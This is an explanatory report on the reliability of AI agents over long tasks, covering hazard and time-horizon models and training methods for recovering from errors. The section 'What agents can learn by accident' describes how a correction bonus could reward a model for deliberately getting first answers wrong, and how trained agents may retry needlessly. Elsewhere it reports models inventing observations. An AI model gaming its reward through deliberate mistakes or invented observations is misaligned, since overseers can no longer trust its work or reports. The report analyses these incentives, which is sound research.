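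Some errors are also much harder to notice than others. Suppose the agent never notices one in five of its errors and repairs the rest at r = 0.25. The long-run hazard then doubles, from about 0.005 to 0.01, and the unnoticed errors cause 60% of the failures. An average repair rate measured mostly on visible errors would make this agent look much safer than it is.

Another assumption is that an agent looking for errors never damages correct work. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, measures both effects of adding an extra model call. The correction rate c is the share of wrong answers that the call puts right, and the corruption rate γ is the share of right answers that it spoils. If a share p₀ of the answers was right to begin with, the call helps only when

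c > γ × p₀/(1 − p₀)

The factor p₀/(1 − p₀) is the number of right answers for each wrong one. It is 3 when 75% of the answers are right and 19 when 95% are, so rechecking that helps a weak model can harm a strong one, which has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. Reitich applies this to a 2024 test in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 maths problems and went from 191 right to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, and the model changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones.

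A long run can tolerate more spoiling of clean work than a single answer can, because an uncorrected error puts every later step at risk and the agent can repair the errors it introduces. In the three-state model, spoiling clean work raises q. With r at 0.25, q would have to rise from 0.03 to 0.18 before the mean time to failure fell back to 53 steps.

### A half-life for agents

Agents' measured success rates fall with task length roughly as the model predicts. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compared the results of six agents on METR's tasks with the predictions of a constant hazard rate. If the hazard is constant, the 50% time horizon is a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

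The half-life then determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long. When horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the same calculation gives a little under two years.

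Ord's curve matched the data about as well as the logistic curve that METR uses, although it has one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He made no formal statistical comparison. He took the match as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can make the whole task fail, and that agents are "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes".

The remark about recovery does not follow, because survival in the three-state model eventually decays exponentially whether or not the agent repairs its errors. An agent that repairs five out of six errors has a half-life of about 150 steps, and so does an agent that repairs nothing but fails at only 0.46% of steps. Their success rates would be almost identical at every task length.

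The growth in agents' time horizons also doesn't show whether they have become better at repairing errors. The longer online version, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), adds that every horizon grows by the same factor only if the hazard falls by that factor throughout the task. In METR's original data the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, which suggests that newer agents fail less at every stage. They could be making fewer errors, repairing more of them or making errors that do less damage. The explanation matters for oversight because a supervisor may feel obliged to read about every error in the log, even if the agent repairs most of them, and she has much less to check if the agent rarely errs.

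People do better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. In the same data, they completed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that take 12 hours, where a constant hazard would give 6%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. He also suggests that the human curve may look this way because it combines people of different ability, and those who succeed at long tasks are mostly the more able ones.

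### When the hazard falls

The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines last, allows the hazard to change with time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

S(t) is the chance of surviving to time t, λ sets the time scale and κ is the shape. When κ is 1, the hazard is constant. When κ is above 1, the hazard rises over time, as it does for a car part that wears out. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute.

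Weibull curves fitted to METR's data in January 2026, and again after new results came out in February, have a shape parameter below 1 for every model. The parameter is mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. The table shows what these values would mean for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 93% | 84% | 74% |
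| Success on 40-hour tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on 160-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% horizon | 13 hours | 6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 2 minutes | 1.5 seconds |

For a given 50% horizon, a lower shape means a higher chance of success on very long tasks and a lower chance on short ones. The human figure therefore doesn't indicate greater reliability at every task length. An employer who needs 99% of tasks to succeed would prefer the agent in the first column.

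The ratio between an agent's 80% and 50% horizons gives a rough check, because a Weibull curve with shape κ implies a ratio of 0.322^(1/κ). Ord gives both horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. tdo (2025) quotes METR's figures for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Shape that this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 0.83 |
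| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 | 0.67 |

All three ratios are below the 0.32 of a constant hazard. The full fits show no trend toward a more human-like shape, although the shape does fall from one model to the next here. Larger models have a lower hazard overall, but shape has no visible link to model size. The shape of any single model is uncertain because there are two numbers to estimate for each model and little data at either end of the curve.

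The Weibull and logistic curves each fit better for seven of the 14 models, so neither is better supported. This tie doesn't support a constant hazard, because the hazard falls on long tasks under both curves. The 99% horizon remains uncertain, however, since the Weibull estimate is about a twentieth of the logistic one.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A falling hazard can appear without any repair if some tasks are easier than others, so it does not by itself show that agents get better as they go, whether by learning about the task or by repairing earlier mistakes. In the three-state model, with repair alone, the hazard rises over the first steps and then stays level.

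The average hazard, or chance of failure per step, can fall over a run even if the agent never repairs a mistake. For example, an agent might face a hazard of 0.1% on half its tasks and 2% on the other half, which averages 1.05% at the start. After 100 steps, it has failed most of the hard tasks, which now make up only 13% of the runs still going, and the average hazard has dropped to 0.34%. After 300 steps the average is 0.11%, though the hazard of each task hasn't changed. Ord notes in a footnote that the hazard could be constant for every task even if the combined curve doesn't show it.

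Tasks of similar length differ a great deal in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has results that vary from run to run on the rest. A half-life describes a chance of failure that the agent faces anew on every run, but the outcome of most of these tasks hardly depends on chance.

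The cause of failures affects how a supervisor should respond to a failed run. If failures were mostly bad luck, she could restart the agent with a fair chance of success. If they depend mostly on the task, a second run will probably fail too, and she would do better to learn which tasks the agent cannot do and assign those to people.

The success rates also don't show when a failed run went wrong. An agent completes a smaller share of two-hour tasks than one-hour tasks, and analysts infer the risk of failure in the second hour from that difference. This assumes that a two-hour task is a one-hour task with another hour added, but it may be a different and harder task.

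Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a reason to doubt the inference. They reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 of METR's tasks and estimated each task's difficulty for an AI separately from how long it takes a person. Difficulty rises steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between two minutes and 30. It is more likely that the 30-minute tasks in the suite happen to be little harder for an AI than the two-minute ones than that agents run almost no risk of failing from the second minute to the thirtieth and then start failing again, as reading the results as a survival curve would imply. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

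Their comparison of statistical models also helps assess whether some agents have a more human-like curve than others. METR's original method lets success decline with task length at a different rate for each AI. A version with one common rate for all 26 AIs predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. Nguyen and Fithian improved on that version by replacing the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a curve, also shared by all the AIs. If a common shape predicts better than separate ones, the differences in κ between individual AIs are probably mostly noise.

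Success rates by task length can therefore show that agents are improving, but not how much of the improvement comes from repair. To estimate q, r and b for a real agent, someone has to go through its runs and record where each error began and how it ended. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether the reliability of long tasks follows any general theory.

### Horizons at the end of 2026

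Horizons have become harder to measure as they have grown. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has marked all measurements above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable.

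The November update by Kinniment and colleagues uses a suite with much longer tasks. According to Faisal, frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have now reached tasks that take people a working week, but they still fall short of people on work that needs judgement and has no checkable answer.

Errors in the human times add further uncertainty. METR defines a task's length as the average time of successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

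An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor also leaves κ unchanged. An error that varies with task length would change κ, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an average expert would need. The agents' success would then fall more slowly with task length than it appears to, and the true κ would be lower.

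A company that wants to leave its agent unsupervised needs to know the task length at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time, however long its 50% horizon becomes. METR does not report the 99% length because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% length could be 35 minutes or two minutes, depending on how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, which the data do not settle.

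## How agents are trained to recover

In the three-state model, an agent becomes more reliable if it makes fewer errors or repairs more of them. The usual training reward doesn't distinguish between these improvements because it is 1 if the finished run passes a final check and 0 if it fails. A migration with no errors therefore earns the same reward as one with six repaired errors. The reward also doesn't show which step caused, detected or fixed an error.

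### Learning repair from the final result

An agent can still learn to repair errors from this reward if training compares several runs of the same task. The standard algorithm for this is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained a second model, called a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average reward of a group of runs instead. In the formula given in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the advantage of run i is

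A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes every action in a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap keeps each update small, and a penalty usually stops the model from drifting far from its starting point.

Suppose the agent tries the migration four times on disposable databases.

| Run | What happens at step 30 | Reward | Advantage |
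|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent converts the dates first, and the import works | 1 | +1 |
| B | The import fails; the agent converts the dates and tries again | 1 | +1 |
| C | The import fails; the agent repeats the same command until it runs out of steps | 0 | −1 |
| D | The import fails; the agent leaves the table out | 0 | −1 |

Run B makes the agent more likely to convert the dates after a failed import. Runs C and D make it less likely to repeat the command or skip the table. The faulty import also becomes less likely, because its advantages across B, C and D add up to −1. The agent therefore learns both to avoid the error and to repair it, without anyone labelling the error or the repair. The signal is noisy because every other action in run B also gets +1, whether or not it helped.

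An outcome reward stops discouraging an error once the agent reliably repairs it. If all four runs in a group pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group, even if three of the runs began with a failed import. The agent also learns nothing if all four runs fail, which is common on hard tasks.

### Paying for a better second answer

An early method, described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), rewarded a model directly for correcting its mistakes. The model answered a maths problem, was told that there might be an error, and tried again without knowing whether its first answer was right. Before training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of problems right at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second. It corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems and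 changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%.

Ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning improved both the first and second attempts, but it did not increase the second attempt's gain over the first. The model learned to get the first answer right and leave it unchanged, which is enough to earn the full reward.

Models fine-tuned on recorded corrections learned from mistakes that were not their own, a familiar weakness of imitation learning. In a programming test, one such model repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, and a model trained with Kumar and colleagues' method repaired 60.6%. But when the two models revised their own programs, the first model's accuracy fell by 1.8 points, while the second's rose by 12.2.

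Their method, SCoRe, has two stages:

1. The model earns a reward only for its second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the untrained model. It therefore continues to make mistakes that it can practise on.
2. The model earns a reward for both answers, plus a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) on the second, where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reimplements SCoRe for comparison and sets α to 10. A right second answer then gets a reward of 11 if the first was wrong, but only 1 if the first was also right. Changing a right answer to a wrong one gets a penalty of 10.

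Before training, a second attempt lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by 11.2 points. After training, it raised the score by 4.4 points, from 60.0% to 64.4%. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. In Reitich's terms, the corruption rate fell from 30% to 2%, while the correction rate rose only from 10% to 14.5%. On programming problems, however, most of the improvement came from additional corrections.

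SCoRe is now mainly of historical interest. Kumar and colleagues trained it on two attempts at a short problem, whereas a long-horizon agent has to notice an error among hundreds of steps. The agent's one advantage is that its tools often return error messages.

### Practising from the point of failure

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, turn each failed tool call into a new exercise. Their method works as follows:

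1. The agent makes eight attempts at a request, and an ordinary GRPO update follows.
2. A program compares each tool call with the correct one and picks out the calls with a wrong format, function or parameter.
3. For a format error, the program writes a standard error message. For other errors, a second language model sees the correct call and writes a realistic message that does not give the answer away, such as one naming the parameter that has the wrong value.
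4. The agent receives the original request, its own failed call and the message, and makes a group of new attempts to continue from there.
5. GRPO compares the new attempts with each other.

The reward combines correct format, the right function and parameters, and a suitable length. The new exercises help most where the agent almost always fails. In a hypothetical case where it succeeds 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and the agent learns nothing from them. If the error message raises its success rate to 30%, 94% of groups contain both successes and failures. Zhang and colleagues give the same reason for the design. They also train on the newest errors first, so that the agent practises on mistakes it still makes.

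The test of Fission-GRPO used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The model completed 42.75% of tasks after training with plain GRPO and 46.75% with Fission-GRPO. The share of tasks completed despite an error rose by 5.7 points, and the share completed without any error rose by 1.75 points, so repairing errors contributed more than avoiding them. With one generic message for all errors, the score was 44%. Practising from the failed call therefore helps even with a generic message, but a specific message helps more.

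The simulated messages also limit what the agent learns, because they teach it what to do after a warning and many errors come without one. If the agent copied billing addresses into the delivery column during training, the second model would write an error message, but a real database would accept the command.

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) finds likely errors by comparing whole runs, so it does not need a known correct tool call. Li and Cai first measured how often untrained Qwen3-8B repairs its errors on two tests of tool use. A stronger model read the logs and found at least one error in 84% of runs. The agent later repaired 19% of its faulty steps, and repaired every error in only 14% of the runs that had any.

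The training system searches for places where runs of the same task took the same actions up to a point, then diverged and ended with different rewards. It also searches for loops, in which the agent repeats the same actions and gets the same results. A stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider. The system restores a saved copy of the environment from after the questionable actions, with any damage still in place, and the agent continues from there with the hint. The update removes the hint from the text so the agent learns to make the repair without it.

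Li and Cai also replace GRPO's single score per run with scores for the actions within it. Suppose eight migration runs are identical until step 30. Four then convert the dates before importing them, and three of those succeed. The other four import the dates as they are, and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.5 before the choice, 0.75 after converting and 0.25 after not converting, so the two actions get advantages of +0.25 and −0.25 before rescaling. Later actions keep that value until the runs divide again. Actions in a repair attempt are credited with the new run's reward minus the original run's, so they get no credit if the reward stays the same.

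This could catch the swapped addresses if the final check compares addresses and some of the runs copy them correctly. In one example from the paper, the agent set a budget limit of 20,000, but the user meant yuan and the tool expected dollars. The tool accepted the number. The agent then noticed the mistake in its own reasoning and changed the limit to 2,857.14 dollars.

*ReflectPO* raised Qwen3-8B's overall score from 39.6 to 45.4 and the 4-billion-parameter version's from 33.2 to 36.6. Reinforce++, a standard algorithm that rewards only outcomes, raised the larger model's score to 41.3. It reduced the number of errors but hardly changed the share that the agent repaired. With *ReflectPO*, the agent repaired 2.49 percentage points more of its faulty steps than with Reinforce++, but nearly four in five still went unrepaired. About half of *ReflectPO*'s lead in the overall score came from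 assigning credit to actions more finely, which involves no practice at repair.

Li and Cai also ran Fission-GRPO on their own training data. The 8B model scored 42.0, about two points more than with plain GRPO, but the 4B model scored 32.0, slightly less than before training. Zhang and colleagues found clear gains at both sizes, so the benefit seems to depend on the model version and the training tasks.

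### Copying the repair without the mistake

A developer can also teach repair by fine-tuning a model on recorded runs that contain errors, but a model trained to copy such runs copies the errors too. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (Ouyang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a mask. Its agents analyse satellite images by writing short programs. A larger model produces the example runs, and the developers keep those that end with the right answer, even if some commands failed along the way.

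During fine-tuning, the student reads the whole run, but the training loss leaves out every action that triggered an error message or broke a rule. In the migration, the student would read the failed date import and its error message but learn to imitate only the conversion that followed. The comparison below used 100 runs for each of 12 tasks and tested the agents on 176 other tasks. "Error turns" is the share of the agent's actions that led to an error.

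| Example runs | 4B: tasks solved | 4B: error turns | 8B: tasks solved | 8B: error turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 45.8% | 19.3% | 53.1% |
| Error-free | 33.5% | 57.4% | 35.2% | 57.8% |
| With errors, all actions copied | 37.5% | 36.9% | 44.9% | 23.7% |
| With errors, mistakes masked | 41.5% | 31.6% | 46.6% | 18.0% |

After training on examples without errors, the agents made more errors than before, which fits the theory of imitation learning. Most of the improvement came from including errors and repairs in the training examples, and the mask added 2 to 4 points of accuracy.

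The mask covers only mistakes that produce an error message. If the larger model had swapped two columns and corrected them later, no message would mark the mistake, and the student would learn to copy the swap.

Reinforcement learning then improved the model far more than the mask had. Starting from the masked 4B model, plain GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward raised accuracy from 41.5% to 58.5% and cut error turns from 31.6% to 10.3%. The drop in error turns means the agent made fewer errors, but it doesn't show whether the agent also became better at repairing the ones it still made. To test that, researchers would have to start trained and untrained models from the same faulty state.

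### When the tools fail

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to recover from tool failures rather than their own errors. A system between the agent and its tools causes up to 40% of calls to go wrong, within a limit for each run. Some calls time out or return an error, while others return plausible but incomplete, outdated or false data. In some runs the agent only has to try again, in others it has to switch to another tool, and in the rest no tool will work, so it should hand the task to a person.

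Chen and colleagues trained a 4B model on 937 customer-service tasks from online retail. During training, the agent had a page of notes listing how often runs had recovered from each type of failure, which tools could replace each other, and when to stop. They then tested it on 402 new retail tasks, with and without the notes.

| Agent | Success with the standard tools | Success with alternative tools added |
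|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Trained | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Untrained, with notes | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained, with notes | 40.8% | 45.5% |

Without the notes, the trained agent kept a gain of 6.3 points with the standard tools and 6.9 with the alternatives. The notes alone gave a larger gain than training did, but they had the advantage of being updated after each test task based on whether the run had succeeded. When no tool failed, every version solved about 64% of tasks, so training had not made the agent worse at ordinary work.

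The gains were smaller outside retail. Without notes, the same agent improved by 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on BFCL (three of its 200 tasks), and its change on telecom tasks was within the noise. Each model had only one training run, so it is unclear how much a second run would differ. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that has learned to recover in one system will recover as well in another. Notes on the new system are cheaper than retraining, and in the airline test they raised the trained agent's gain to 9 points.

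Exposure to failures can also interfere with learning the task. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B model to plan trips while a random share of its tool calls returned an error. They then tested it with tools that always worked. Its success rate hardly changed when up to 5% of training calls failed, but dropped clearly at 10%. They attribute the drop to the agent having too few successful runs to learn from. Their example runs averaged about nine tool calls, and at a 10% failure rate only 39% of nine-call runs would have no failed calls.

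Chen and colleagues used a much higher failure rate without this damage, probably because they gave the agent more help. Half of the runs in each group had no injected failures, the early exercises allowed at most two, and the notes included suggestions for what to try. Unsuccessful runs also earned partial credit. Without it, all runs of the same task would have earned the same reward in 38% of the training tasks. Wu and colleagues did not test their agents with failing tools, so their result shows the harm from training with failures but not any benefit.

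### What agents can learn by accident

A bonus for correcting mistakes can also reward making them. With SCoRe's bonus at α = 10, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11 in total, while two right answers earn 2, so a model could earn more by deliberately getting the first answer wrong. The original SCoRe experiments show no sign of this happening on a large scale, as first-answer accuracy rose by 7.4 points on maths and fell by 1.3 points on programming.

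Fission-GRPO and ReflectPO are safer in that the agent cannot increase its reward for a repair by making the mistake more likely. When the agent practises a repair, the mistake is already part of its input, and only the actions after the mistake earn credit.

Training can also discourage repairs, because many developers subtract points for long runs and repairs add turns. Ouyang and colleagues give a successful run 10 points, minus 0.1 per turn and 0.25 per error. Suppose four runs succeed. Three take 12 turns without an error and earn 8.8 each, and the fourth makes two errors, repairs them and finishes in 16 turns, earning 7.9. GRPO gives the fourth run an advantage of −1.73 and so discourages all its actions, including the repairs. The advantage would be the same if the fourth run had earned only slightly less than the others, because GRPO divides each run's difference from the mean by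 the group's standard deviation.

Ouyang and colleagues set the advantage to zero for the final repair in a successful run that scores below average. They do the same for mistakes in a successful run that scores above average, which GRPO would otherwise reinforce. This raised accuracy from 63.1% to 65.9% and reduced error turns from 7.7% to 6.1%.

Agents trained to recover may also retry needlessly. *BENCH2ROBUST* halves the reward if the agent makes the same call three times and cuts it to zero after four. Even so, when Chen and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, training collapsed within 30 rounds and more than 80% of the behaviour they tracked was repetition. They warn that training for persistence could lead agents to retry too much against real services. In their simulator, a call that returns an error never changes anything, so retrying after an error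 is safer than it is in practice. A real payment can go through before the connection times out, and a second attempt would then charge the customer twice.

The same agents received no extra reward for stopping when no tool could work or for handing the task to a person, though an unfinished run could receive up to 0.3 for completing some of the required actions. Chen and colleagues left out a reward for stopping because it might teach the agent to give up too early. The instruction to stop came from the notes, so an agent running without them has had little training in when to ask for help.

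## What reinforcement learning changes in an agent's behaviour

Researchers can test whether reinforcement learning leads an agent to make fewer mistakes or to correct more of them by putting models with and without this training in the same situation and comparing what they do next. The comparison is especially informative just after a mistake, because language models without this training often handle that moment badly.

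### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, adds its number to a running total and reports the new total. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

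Accuracy per turn also fell as runs went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The decline therefore means new mistakes became more frequent. Either the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could have caused this.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of past mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a faultless history, the model did worse than at turn 1, so length alone lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

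Larger models coped better with long histories but not with errors in them. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and another model with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they got worse as the share of errors in it rose.

An error can also persist without causing any new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B number the records in a ledger, again without written reasoning. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's past answers by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still 10 too high at least 16 steps later. In another 20 runs, Serval reminded the model of the true count before each new record, and it returned to the right count within two steps.

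Agents that use tools show a similar weakness. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models chose among four possible actions, and their probability of choosing a particular call rose from 0.06 before they tried it to 0.54 after they saw it fail. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed agent runs and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 48% of failures in ALFWorld, a simulated household, 33% in the online shop WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a set of research questions. These estimates are rough, since an agent may also repeat itself because the task is too hard for it to find an alternative.

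### Why reasoning models did better

The Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, trained with reinforcement learning, in which they reason in writing before each answer. Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in this mode. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

They offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for completing the task, which may weaken its tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. Alternatively, the model may do better because the software removes its old reasoning after each turn, so it works out every turn afresh. The reasoning they inspected never referred back to earlier answers. The experiment can't separate these explanations because thinking mode comes with both the reinforcement learning and the removal of old reasoning.

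Their other tests don't settle the matter either. Gemma3 12B, which has no thinking mode, did better when it saw only the most recent turns, so a shorter history can help without any training. Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still self-conditioned, but their old reasoning had to stay in the history because they stopped reasoning when it was removed. A better test would keep the old reasoning in the history of a model trained with reinforcement learning.

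Removing history is riskier for an agent than for a model adding numbers. The model doesn't need to see a wrong total again, but a failed command comes with an error message that the agent may need. *Feedback That Backfires* warns that deleting a failed call and trying again is not enough, because the model then sees the same text that led to the call.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) compared ways of presenting a failed call to 13 open models. When a note about the failed exchange replaced it, Llama models were very bad at stopping to report errors they could not fix. Keeping the exchange and adding the note as a new message avoided this.

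Repairing one error may also help the agent repair later ones. *When to Intervene?* (2026) compared pairs of errors that an agent repaired in the same run. The later repair took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of pairs of the same type, compared with 63.5% of all pairs. Part of this gap may not come from learning, because errors of the same type probably take similar numbers of steps to repair and so tie more often, and ties count as "no more steps".

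Reasoning also does not always correct a model's early mistake. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. In 58 attempts, the model started with a wrong belief and then worked out the correct solution, but in 36 of them it returned to the wrong belief. Models invented observations in 58% of the attempts with the shortest reasoning and 85% of those with the longest. Harder puzzles may have caused both the longer reasoning and the invented observations.

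### Trained and untrained agents in the same state

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO training on two tasks in which a program can score individual actions. In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a grid of ice to a goal without falling into a hole. The researchers can calculate the exact value of every move, assuming perfect play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees its test results and revises it, up to ten times. Each action's score is the share of tests the submitted program passes.

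Zhu and colleagues collected states from the middle of runs, half from each model. In every state, they drew 16 actions from each model and compared the average scores. They then repeated the comparison in states just after an error they had inserted. In FrozenLake, the error was a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model altered the program so that it passed fewer tests.

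| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states in which the trained model chose better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Error states in which the trained model chose better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Runs completed from error states, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Runs completed from error states, untrained model | 38.6% | 22.9% |

In ordinary states, the trained model's actions were on average no better than the untrained model's, and if anything slightly worse. After errors, the trained model did better than the untrained one. It did worse early in a run and better later, perhaps because more had gone wrong by then.

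The FrozenLake result may be related to self-conditioning. The best move from any square on the grid doesn't depend on how the agent got there, but after a wrong move, a language model still sees that move in its history. If seeing it worsens the untrained model's choices more than the trained model's, that would explain why the comparison reverses after an error. The error states may also differ from the ordinary ones in other ways, such as distance from the goal.

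Zhu and colleagues found the same advantage with errors the models had made themselves as with injected errors, which they describe as stand-ins for real ones. They cut off 191 BFCL runs just after a faulty tool call and had each model take the next action. The trained model corrected the call 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model.

### Better runs without better steps

The same pattern developed gradually during training. Zhu and colleagues fixed 512 states for each task and repeatedly scored the actions the model chose in them. On DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for a whole run rose by 0.331, while the average score of a single action fell by 0.097. On FrozenLake, the reward for runs also rose and the score of single actions tended to fall.

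This is unsurprising, because the reward ignores errors that the agent later repairs. In DeepCoder-MT, a weaker action may even be sensible, because an agent with ten attempts can submit a rough program to see which tests fail. Doing so lowers its step score.

The 512 states also come from the untrained model's runs, and the trained agent may no longer reach many of them. The curve therefore doesn't show that the trained agent makes more errors in its own runs. This problem affects the matched-state comparison less, since half of its states came from the trained model.

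Zhu and colleagues also measured how probable each model's actions were under the other on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They defined an action's surprise as the negative logarithm of its probability. Under the untrained model, average surprise was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the untrained model's own. The two ranges overlapped heavily, so the trained agent mostly took actions that the untrained one might also have taken.

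Whole runs differed much more. For each run, Zhu and colleagues summed the log ratio of the trained and untrained models' probabilities. The total was about 228 in the trained model's successful runs and 26 in the untrained model's. Among runs of similar length, the gap was still 186. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes the agent better at combining plausible actions into a complete run.

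The figures for runs are weaker evidence than those from matched states. They include the model's written reasoning, while the figures for single actions do not, so a change in how the model reasons or words its thoughts would widen the gap. A model also tends to give its own runs a higher probability than another model does, whether or not those runs are better.

### When turns run out

An agent that relies on repairing its mistakes needs enough turns to do so. Zhu and colleagues gave the agents either the full number of turns or a fraction of it, and told them how many they had left. The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in eight attempts. BudgetMix is a training method they propose as a remedy, and InterCode-SQL is a test of database queries.

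| Task and turns allowed | Untrained | Standard GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, a quarter | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| FrozenLake, all 70 | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT, a quarter | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| DeepCoder-MT, all 10 | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| BFCL, a quarter | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| BFCL, all 24 | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| InterCode-SQL, a quarter | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% |
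| InterCode-SQL, all 10 | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

With a quarter of the turns, standard training did not help on any of the four tasks. The larger Qwen3-8B lost even more on DeepCoder-MT, falling from 42.8% before training to 31.5% after. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks become impossible with so few turns, but an agent can in principle solve any DeepCoder-MT task with its first submission.

BudgetMix changes only the number of turns allowed in training. For each task, the system picks a limit at random from ten values between 10% and 100% of the full turn allowance. The prompt includes the limit, and a run that exceeds it gets no reward. A low limit leaves the agent little room for repairs, so it has to get more right the first time, while higher limits still let it practise long runs.

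Across both model sizes and three training algorithms, BudgetMix raised the success rate by an average of 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half, 4.0 with three quarters and about one with all of them. The quality of single actions held steady or rose slightly during training, and in ordinary states the trained agent chose better actions than the untrained model.

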